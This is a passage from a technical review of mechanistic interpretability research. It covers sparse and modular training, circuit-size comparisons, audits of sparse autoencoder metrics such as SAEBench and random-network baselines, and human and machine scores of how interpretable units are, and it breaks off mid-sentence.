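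Normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size before the model makes its prediction, can make a small circuit perform misleadingly well. If pruning removes most of the activity, normalisation magnifies what remains, so a handful of nodes can have the influence that many had before. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits became much larger.

These results are weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' work than against Drori's own circuits. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that Gao and colleagues' mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 nodes. Drori also blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. However, the 16-fold difference comes from comparing pruned circuits, so the comparison should be repeated with a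 method that finds faithful ones. A commenter on the post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, much as VPD does when it decomposes weights.

### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test whether a short rule can predict when a single weight matters across ordinary text, without using tasks or pruning. They set the weight to zero, find the positions where the model's predictions change most, and show these to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules as small Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

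To score a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only at positions where the rule holds. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where $f$ holds. Let $L_{\neg f}$ be the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ does *not* hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

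Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

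A rule that is always true would get a perfect score, because it restores the weight everywhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that holds at more than half of all positions. A random rule at that limit would score about 0.5. The test is still not very strict, since a rule that covers half the text needs to capture only three quarters of a weight's effect. Some rules do much better. The `import` rule, for example, covers few positions and has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

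A rule might fit only the text that the language model saw. To check for this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided the text into 12 parts. They wrote and chose the rules on one part, tested them once on another, and then on each of the remaining ten. The *robust* rate counts only weights whose average score over those ten parts passes the threshold and is reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight. All figures are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled.

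| Model | Same text | One new part | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The robust rates are lower than the 12 to 31% that the abstract reports, but they show a clearer contrast between the sparse models and Pythia, an ordinary pretrained model. The best sparse model scores about three times as high as Pythia on the original text and nearly 40 times as high on the robust measure. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the differences between weights' scores persisted from one part of the text to another, compared with 47% in Pythia.

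Some of the gap probably comes from studying single weights. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure. In the sparse models, high-impact weights were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of them passed the robust test. The dense models had hardly any such weights. The models also differ in other ways. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's two models as having the same architecture, but the only dense model Drori lists is 128 units wide, and the sparse ones are 1,024 to 4,096 wide.

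The absolute rates also depended on which language model wrote the rules. Changing it moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The form of the rule mattered too. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

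The outcome measured here is the accuracy of descriptions, and describing more parts accurately does not necessarily make a model less work to study. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights received separate descriptions, such as one-digit or two-digit numbers. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so a reader still has to find out what it does. Even in the best model, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust description.

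### Training for modules

*Brain-inspired modular training* (BIMT), which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at modularity as well as sparsity. It gives each unit a position in space and adds a penalty for long connections,

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between units $i$ and $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. Every so often, the method also swaps the positions of units in the same layer if this lowers the penalty. Swapping doesn't change what the network computes, but it lets strong connections become short and therefore cheap.

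*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT helps an algorithm find circuits. The networks classified handwritten digits, and the algorithm looked for the units that distinguish an 8 from a 3, which Nainani takes to be a circuit for detecting circles. The circuit left out 98.6% of the connections in the BIMT network, compared with 95.5% in a network with an ordinary L1 penalty and 86.4% in one with no penalty. The BIMT circuit also reproduced its full network's outputs more closely than the other two did. On a second task, detecting straight lines, the L1 network's circuit was about as accurate as the BIMT one, so much of the benefit there may come from sparsity rather than modularity.

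Nainani timed the computer's search, which doesn't show how long a person would need to understand the result. The search took 93.8 seconds on the BIMT network and 95.4 seconds on the unpenalised one, a saving of 1.7%. On the line task the saving was 2.3%. The algorithm has to test every activation in either network, which probably explains why a large change in structure made so little difference. In exchange for these small savings, swapping units raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower.

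Soligo and colleagues applied a similar method to small networks that move an agent around a grid. They replaced the penalty on $|w|$ with one on $\log(|w| + 1)$, which favours one strong connection over several weak ones. Under an L1 penalty, two weights of 0.5 are penalised as much as one weight of 1. Under the logarithmic penalty, the two weights add 0.81 and the single weight adds 0.69. As they increased the penalty, the networks split into a separate module for each direction of movement. For instance, the inputs for an object's horizontal position ended up beside the outputs for moving left and right. The clearest modules required both relocating units and penalising distance.

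Average returns fell moderately. When the penalty was strong, networks trained to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles also gave more weight to the goal and less to the obstacles. Such a network may be easier for a reader to divide up partly because it no longer does everything the original did. The task also limits how far the modules can separate. When an agent had to go to one of two keys, both modules kept using the signal identifying the target key, however strong the penalty, because both needed it.

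Soligo and colleagues mainly measured how separate the modules were, but they also changed weights in the finished networks to check what each module did. Changing weights is a better test than inspecting a diagram. But the networks have only two hidden layers of 32 units each, so someone could plausibly work out their behaviour without modules.

### Removing attention connections after pretraining

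People who want to understand an existing model can't retrain it from scratch. Gao and colleagues began to address this problem by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

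Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, modify the existing model itself. In an ordinary attention head, every position receives at least a little information from every earlier one. They add a gate to each of these connections and train the model to close as many gates as possible without exceeding a set loss $\tau$:

$$\min \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau.$$

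Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. Training automatically increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below $\tau$ and reduces it when the loss is above $\tau$.

This left 0.22% of attention connections active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. According to the abstract, the original loss was preserved, but the targets allowed a small increase, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo. That is a far smaller sacrifice than Gao and colleagues made, although the MLP layers remain as dense as before. The GPT-2 experiments also used texts of only 64 tokens.

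Draye and colleagues also measured circuit size. They ranked attention heads and connections by their effect on the answer and counted how many they had to keep to explain 90% of the model's preference for it. The modified models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When copying a sequence of letters, the modified GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61. I think the head counts are more informative, because a model that has lost over 99% of its connections can hardly have circuits with many connections.

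For GPT-2, Draye and colleagues also used transcoders to trace how features influence each other through attention. The modified model needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a typical influence, and computing each graph took minutes instead of several hours. This speedup helps anyone who works with such graphs, especially an AI agent that runs hundreds of them. But like the seconds Nainani reported, these figures measure computing time, and nobody measured how long readers took to interpret the graphs.

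### Small circuits in ordinary models

All of these comparisons need a fair estimate of circuit size in the ordinary model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common view that dense transformers don't naturally expose interpretable units for this purpose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges part of that view. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers".

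Earlier work had found that circuits of MLP units were much larger than circuits of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues closed the gap without retraining the model, by changing the method in two ways. First, they looked at individual units, whereas earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of many units. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced the usual estimate of each unit's importance, which averages over several intermediate inputs, with one that needs a single backward pass through a linear approximation of the model. About 200 units were then enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it.

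The choice of method can change the measured size of a circuit by a factor of 100, more than the 16-fold difference from sparse training, but the two factors aren't directly comparable. Gao and colleagues treated individual MLP units as nodes in their dense models, so they avoided the mistake that had inflated earlier measurements. They also pruned the whole network and counted edges, whereas Arora and colleagues counted MLP units and left the attention layers intact. The 16-fold figure does assume that the pruning algorithm is equally good at finding small circuits in sparse and dense models. If it does worse on dense models, a better algorithm would reduce the difference.

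A circuit with few units can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections as well, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness on the verb task. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned a small circuit of 257 units, each with a description written by a language model. To interpret it, they selected by hand 23 units with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's answer as expected. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and they look to automatic grouping and better descriptions to make interpretation easier.

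## Audits of the metrics: noise, disagreement and random networks

The training experiments mostly use one score to evaluate another, so their evidence is reliable only if the scores are. Several researchers have therefore tested the scores by repeating measurements, applying them to untrained networks, and checking whether different scores agree. Most of this work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

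### How noise limits prediction

A score that changes whenever someone repeats the measurement can't predict anything else well. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define a score's *reliability* as the share of the differences between the things measured that would reappear with a new random seed. If the true values of a set of networks have variance $\tau^2$ and noise adds variance $\sigma^2$, the reliability is

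$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Independent noise doesn't change how two quantities vary together on average, but it widens the spread of each. A correlation divides the first by the second, so it shrinks. Let $X$ be a metric, $Y$ the time that readers take, and $r^*$ the correlation between their true values. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

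$$r_{\text{obs}} = r^* \sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}.$$

Since $r^*$ can't exceed 1, the square root is the ceiling on the observed correlation. If the metric has a reliability of 0.9 and the reading times have a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$, and a true correlation of 0.6 would be observed as about 0.40. A perfectly reliable metric would raise the ceiling only to 0.71, because the reading times would still be noisy. Averaging over more readers helps more. The average of $K$ measurements, each with reliability $\rho$, has a reliability of $K\rho/(1 + (K-1)\rho)$, so four readers per network would raise the reliability of the reading times to 0.8 and the ceiling to 0.85.

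Human ratings can easily be less reliable than the metric they are compared with. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), human ratings averaged by occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093. If Spearman's assumptions hold, even a perfect measure of the true values would correlate with these averages at only about 0.30.

The ceiling holds only if the errors in the two measures are independent and average to zero, and even then the observed correlation can exceed it by chance in a small sample. Dividing a weak correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true one can also give impossible values. Li and Ni did this for two scores of how difficult training images are, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. The ceiling is therefore more useful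 for planning an experiment than for correcting a weak correlation afterwards.

Noise severely limits how well some auto-interpretability scores can correlate with other measures. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how well differences between latents' scores persisted when one step of the scoring changed. Their most stable score was *detection*, in which a language model uses a description to pick out the passages that activate a latent. Rewording the description left most of the differences intact, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models they tested. With a new random draw of example passages, the reliabilities were only 0.18 and 0.07. At those reliabilities, detection scores from a single draw could correlate at no more than about 0.42 and 0.27 with even a perfect measure of how long each latent takes to understand. The ten best-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with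 the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, so a researcher who uses one draw to select the ten most interpretable latents may be selecting an arbitrary ten.

Averages over many latents are steadier. The mean detection score in one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the reliability of an average also depends on which networks a researcher compares. Suppose repeated measurements of a network's average have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the networks' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.03, the reliability is 0.9. If the networks are more alike, and their true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the reliability falls to 0.5.

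### Scores on untrained networks

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and one way to check is to apply it where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper gives a similar example using a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Presumably the activations carried enough information about the words for the classifier to learn the task on its own.

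Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) ran this kind of check on SAEs. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Then they trained SAEs on the activations of the original and randomised models and computed auto-interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores separate trained from random models with one layer.

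As a control, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on meaningless input, with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token. Scores on this input were close to chance, so the scoring method doesn't produce high scores for everything.

A random layer can get a high score because it scrambles its input without destroying the structure. If an input $x$ is a combination of a few features, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

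$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The same few features are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "Tuesday" in an untrained model, and "the word Tuesday" correctly describes that latent. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this sparse structure or even add to it, but they leave open whether preserving or adding structure explains their result.

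The latents of a random network may really be easy to describe, so a high score isn't necessarily a mistake. But the descriptions then reflect the input text, and there is no learned behaviour to explain. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised models that the scores had missed. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in randomised models usually responded to one or a few. An average that gives equal credit to "the word Tuesday" and to an abstract idea is a poor measure of how hard the abstract latents are to work out, and these probably take up most of a reader's time.

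Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomised model alongside the real one. If the trained model scores 0.85, the random one 0.80, and guessing 0.50, the trained model is 0.35 above chance but only 0.05 above the random model. Treating that 0.05 as a corrected score would be risky, since training may also make latents more abstract and therefore harder to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other baselines for narrower questions, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained model.

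Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction throughout training. These SAEs had an average auto-interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. However, each direction could still turn by about 37°, enough to give it a component of 0.6 along whatever feature training found useful. A random direction in the same 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a component of about 0.02, so these SAEs could still learn a lot. Stricter versions did worse. With the directions completely fixed, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%. With the weights that determine when each latent is active fixed instead, only about 30% of latents had an auto-interpretability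 score above 0.7.

Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Someone who looked only at reconstruction would have rated the four about equally.

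Another check changes the concept labels but not the network. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures of how well a description fits a unit don't change after massive changes to the concept labels. Plain accuracy would barely change for a rare concept. If the concept is present in 1% of inputs, deleting half its labels changes accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

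### Three tests of SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight metrics and has become the standard benchmark for SAEs. Only two of the metrics don't use concept labels.

| Metric | What it measures | Needs concept labels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, at a given sparsity | No |
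| Auto-interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a latent is active | No |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents identify a concept, such as a text's language | Yes |
| Feature absorption | Whether the latents for words' first letters miss some of the words | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about, say, a city and leaves other facts alone | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept, such as gender | Yes |
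| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class, such as a profession, damages only that class's classifier | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject but not of others | Yes, as texts and test questions sorted by subject |

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the metrics of general quality in three ways. First, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For auto-interpretability, the average score was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004. If two SAEs were scored once each, their scores would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. TPP was far noisier. With 50 latents removed, its average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the score.

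Chanin then trained SAEs and scored them at intervals. A useful metric should generally improve as an SAE learns. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP got worse during training, so an untrained SAE would score best. Even with the usual 10 latents removed, SCR fell during training for two of four SAEs.

In these runs, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs and 0.08 for four similar SAEs that differed in a single setting. The second figure matters more in practice, because researchers who develop SAEs usually compare similar ones. Some of the drop in correlation is unavoidable, because the same noise distorts rankings more when the true differences are small. But Chanin had already excluded the metrics whose signal was weaker than their noise, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

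Chanin trained each of the four similar SAEs three times and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 scores (counting different settings of the same metric separately). Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and none measured auto-interpretability. On several other scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed, a different SAE scored best in each of the three training runs. These comparisons used one language model, and three runs are few for estimating how much of the variation comes from each source.

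The last test used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how closely each of 35 SAEs matched the truth. Sparse probing scores rose with true quality, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the SAEs could be expected to capture. For TPP at its usual setting, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents removed and −0.64 with 500. SCR at its usual setting also ranked 11 of the trained SAEs above one that Chanin had built to be perfect.

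Both of the metrics that failed use concept labels, but so does the one that did best overall, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Labels evidently don't guarantee a good metric, but the audit provides little evidence for label-free metrics either. Chanin couldn't test auto-interpretability on the artificial data because those features have no meaning to put into words. The average auto-interpretability score is repeatable, but whether it tracks the true quality of an SAE is still unknown.

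### Disagreement between scores

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared seven scores across 27 vision SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three image models and three sets of images. None of the scores needs a prepared list of concepts. They include sparsity, reconstruction and *coherence*, which is the similarity of the two most similar directions in an SAE's dictionary. Two others are meant to measure interpretability more directly. The *monosemanticity score* measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, and the auto-interpretability score adapts the usual one to use written captions of parts of an image.

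Only three of the 21 pairs of scores had a correlation above 0.6 in absolute value, and only one of those had the expected sign. In one of the other two, SAEs with fewer active latents had more similar directions in their dictionaries, although in theory SAEs should have both few active latents and dissimilar directions. The monosemanticity and auto-interpretability scores didn't correlate strongly with each other or with any other score.

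Some of these low correlations have simple causes. One score, the share of pairs of latents that are ever active on the same image, was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The average share of active latents was about 50%, 20% and 0.8% for the three types of SAE and hardly varied within a type, so any correlation with sparsity is mostly a comparison of three designs, which also differ in other ways. Those designs had average auto-interpretability scores of 0.26, 0.08 and 0.35. The middle design did much worse than the other two, but a linear correlation mostly misses this.

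Among the nine SAEs of the simplest type, coherence was 0.3146 for every SAE trained on one image model and 0.2111 for every SAE trained on the other two, whichever images the researchers used. By a rough calculation, the closest pair among 12,288 random directions would score about 0.3 in the first model's 384 dimensions and 0.2 in the others' 768. The score most likely came from random starting directions that training had left in place.

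Chiaburu and colleagues also checked their auto-interpretability score against people. Sixteen participants looked at images that activated a latent, described what it responded to, and predicted how active it would be on parts of new images. The correlation between their accuracy and the language model's was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This is weak support for the score because the interval is wide and the correlation covers only 14 images from two latents, one for branches and one for water, after the researchers set aside six images on which the latent was inactive. The result suggests that the same images are difficult for people and the model, but two latents are too few to show whether latents with higher scores are clearer to people.

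Low correlations need not mean that the scores are bad. The scores may measure different qualities of an SAE, such as reconstruction and clear latents. Both are worth having, but an SAE can have one without the other, so valid measures of them should not correlate strongly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that merging their metrics into a single score would not be meaningful, because users care about different things and any weighting would be arbitrary. Noise can also lower the correlation between scores. If two scores have a true correlation of 0.9 but each has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.45.

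This reply is weaker when two scores are supposed to measure the same thing. The same metric, SCR, had correlations with true quality of opposite signs when 10 latents were removed and when 500 were. Sparse probing ranked Chanin's similar SAEs in partly opposite orders when it used one latent and when it used ten (a rank correlation of −0.4). The monosemanticity and auto-interpretability scores are also both meant to show whether a latent has a single clear meaning.

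Disagreement also limits how well the scores can individually predict reading time. If several scores are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any other quantity add up to at most 1. Two such scores can't both have a correlation above 0.71 with reading time, and if seven predicted it equally well, each would have a correlation of at most 0.38. The scores could still predict reading time well in combination, but choosing how to combine them would require data on reading times.

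### Training for the score

Researchers also use scores to choose between designs, which makes noise a bigger problem. If someone scores many SAEs using a metric with a reliability of 0.5 and picks the one that scores 0.04 above average, they should expect it to score only about 0.02 above average when they measure it again. Repeated measurement solves this problem, but it doesn't help when an SAE gets a better score by becoming harder to understand.

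*Feature absorption* is a well-studied example. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for "snake", so both are active whenever the word "snake" appears. The SAE can avoid this by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "snake" latent and keeping the general latent off for that word. If the two directions are at right angles and each has length 1, the total activation at "snake" falls from 2 across two latents to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ in one, which reduces the penalty and leaves the reconstruction exactly the same. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this holds in general for a pair of features where one implies the other, so optimising for sparsity encourages absorption.

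The resulting latent looks like "starts with S" but has arbitrary exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a latent that is active for 95% of the right words and inexplicably misses the other 5%. A researcher who ablated it to test whether the model uses first letters would see no effect on an exception such as "snake", and could wrongly conclude that the model treats that word differently.

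Sparsity can also remove the specific concepts and leave only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens. Suppose $k$ related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together, and each differs from the general concept "fruit" by an amount $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and reconstruct the input perfectly. A single "fruit" latent costs only $\lambda$ but adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

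$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is 1.2 with separate latents and 1.15 with the shared one, so training favours the SAE that doesn't distinguish apples from pears. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 cases on artificial data, and in all of them the switch came within 15% of the predicted threshold.

Absorption can get worse while label-free scores improve. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and auto-interpretability generally improved, but absorption increased in every type of SAE. It increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific concepts at several levels. Matryoshka SAEs also had the least absorption overall, but they reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading designs at the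 same sparsity, so someone comparing SAEs only on reconstruction and sparsity would not have chosen them.

Karvonen and colleagues could detect absorption only because their test uses concept labels. First letters are unusually easy to label, since anyone can check which words start with S. Nobody has such labels for most of what a language model represents, so absorption could go unnoticed there.

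## Experiments with human participants: recognising units and simulating small models

The automatic scores conflict so often that choosing between them requires results from people. Most experiments with human participants either show them what activates a single unit and ask them to judge new examples, or have them carry out a small model's calculations by hand.

### Choosing between two images

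*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *two-image task* for units in vision networks. A participant sees some reference images that activate a unit strongly, some that activate it weakly, and two new images, then says which new image activates the unit more strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the references were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when the references were ordinary photographs.

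In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the task to test whether larger models have clearer units. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Each question showed nine references of each kind, and each participant answered 40 questions, each about a different unit of the same model. For each model, 63 participants covered 84 randomly chosen units, so 30 people judged each unit.

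With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine models. Someone who knew the answer 60% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score the same. No newer model had clearer units than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Neither more parameters nor more training images made units clearer.

These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images are among those that activate the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that people recognised better than others in the easy version were not reliably easier to recognise in the harder ones. A score of 80%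 therefore shows that people can recognise a unit's most extreme examples, but they understand much less well the weaker signals it also sends to the rest of the network.

The researchers used the same data to directly test a measure computed from activations alone. They expected people to find a unit easier if it was active on few images, because it would then respond to something specific, but they found no meaningful relationship. Units whose activity was concentrated in one part of the image were no easier either. Thirty answers give only a rough score for a single unit (if the true rate is 80%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points), but noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong effect. The units came from ordinary networks, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from training a network to be sparse.

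The dataset includes a reaction time for every response, but a unit's interpretability score counts only correct answers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes two more demanding tasks for SAE latents in vision models. In one, participants click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image, and in the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

### Replacing the participant with an image model

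Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried replacing the participants with a program that picks whichever new image looks more like one of the strongly activating references. Its agreement with people was moderate in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and worse in later ones.

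Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the workshop version of their study of 835 models, improved on this with the *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS). They measure the similarity $f$ of two images with DreamSim, a vision model fine-tuned to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. The similarity of a new image $q$ to a set of references $E$ is the average

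$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} f(q, e).$$

Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly. For each new image, the method calculates how much closer it is to the strongly activating references than to the others:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-).$$

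The choice is right if $\Delta_+$ is larger than $\Delta_-$. To get a graded score instead of a yes or no, the method converts the difference into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The MIS is the average over $N = 20$ pairs of new images:

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_{+,i} - \Delta_{-,i})\big).$$

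The paper gives $\alpha = 0.16$, and the researchers presumably divided by this value rather than multiplying by it. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 cannot produce a score above about 0.65, and many units score far higher. Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the others, and $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then $\Delta_+ = 0.30$, $\Delta_- = -0.05$, and the probability is $\sigma(0.35/0.16) \approx 0.90$.

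The MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human scores limits any such correlation to about 0.82, so another measure could do only slightly better on these data. The correlation was 0.98 for averages over each model's units, calculated across 14 experimental conditions because two of the nine models appeared in several settings. If these conditions include the harder versions of the task, as seems likely, part of the 0.98 correlation reflects differences in task difficulty rather than differences between models.

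Matching old data is easier than predicting new results, so the researchers also ran a new experiment. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out units that people had already judged. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high group in both models, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. 236 new participants did the two-image task. They scored higher on the high group, and lower on the low group, than earlier participants had on random units. Their scores were close to the values the MIS had predicted.

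The researchers then scored more than 70 million units, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The best units scored about the same in every model, and most of the difference between models came from their least interpretable units. Wider layers scored higher than narrow layers of the same type, which fits the idea that a network with more units has less need to store several features in one unit. Width may be correlated with other properties, such as a layer's depth, so this evidence is only suggestive.

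An untrained ResNet-50 already had an MIS well above chance, just as SAE latents from untrained language models got good auto-interpretability scores. Its MIS rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell slowly as the network became more accurate. Selecting the network with the highest MIS would therefore favour one that had only begun to learn.

### Written descriptions of language-model units

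For language models, the best-known substitute for human participants is the auto-interpretability score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to units in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a description of each unit and then, given only the description, predicted how active the unit would be on each token of a set of passages. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ the predicted one, the score is their correlation:

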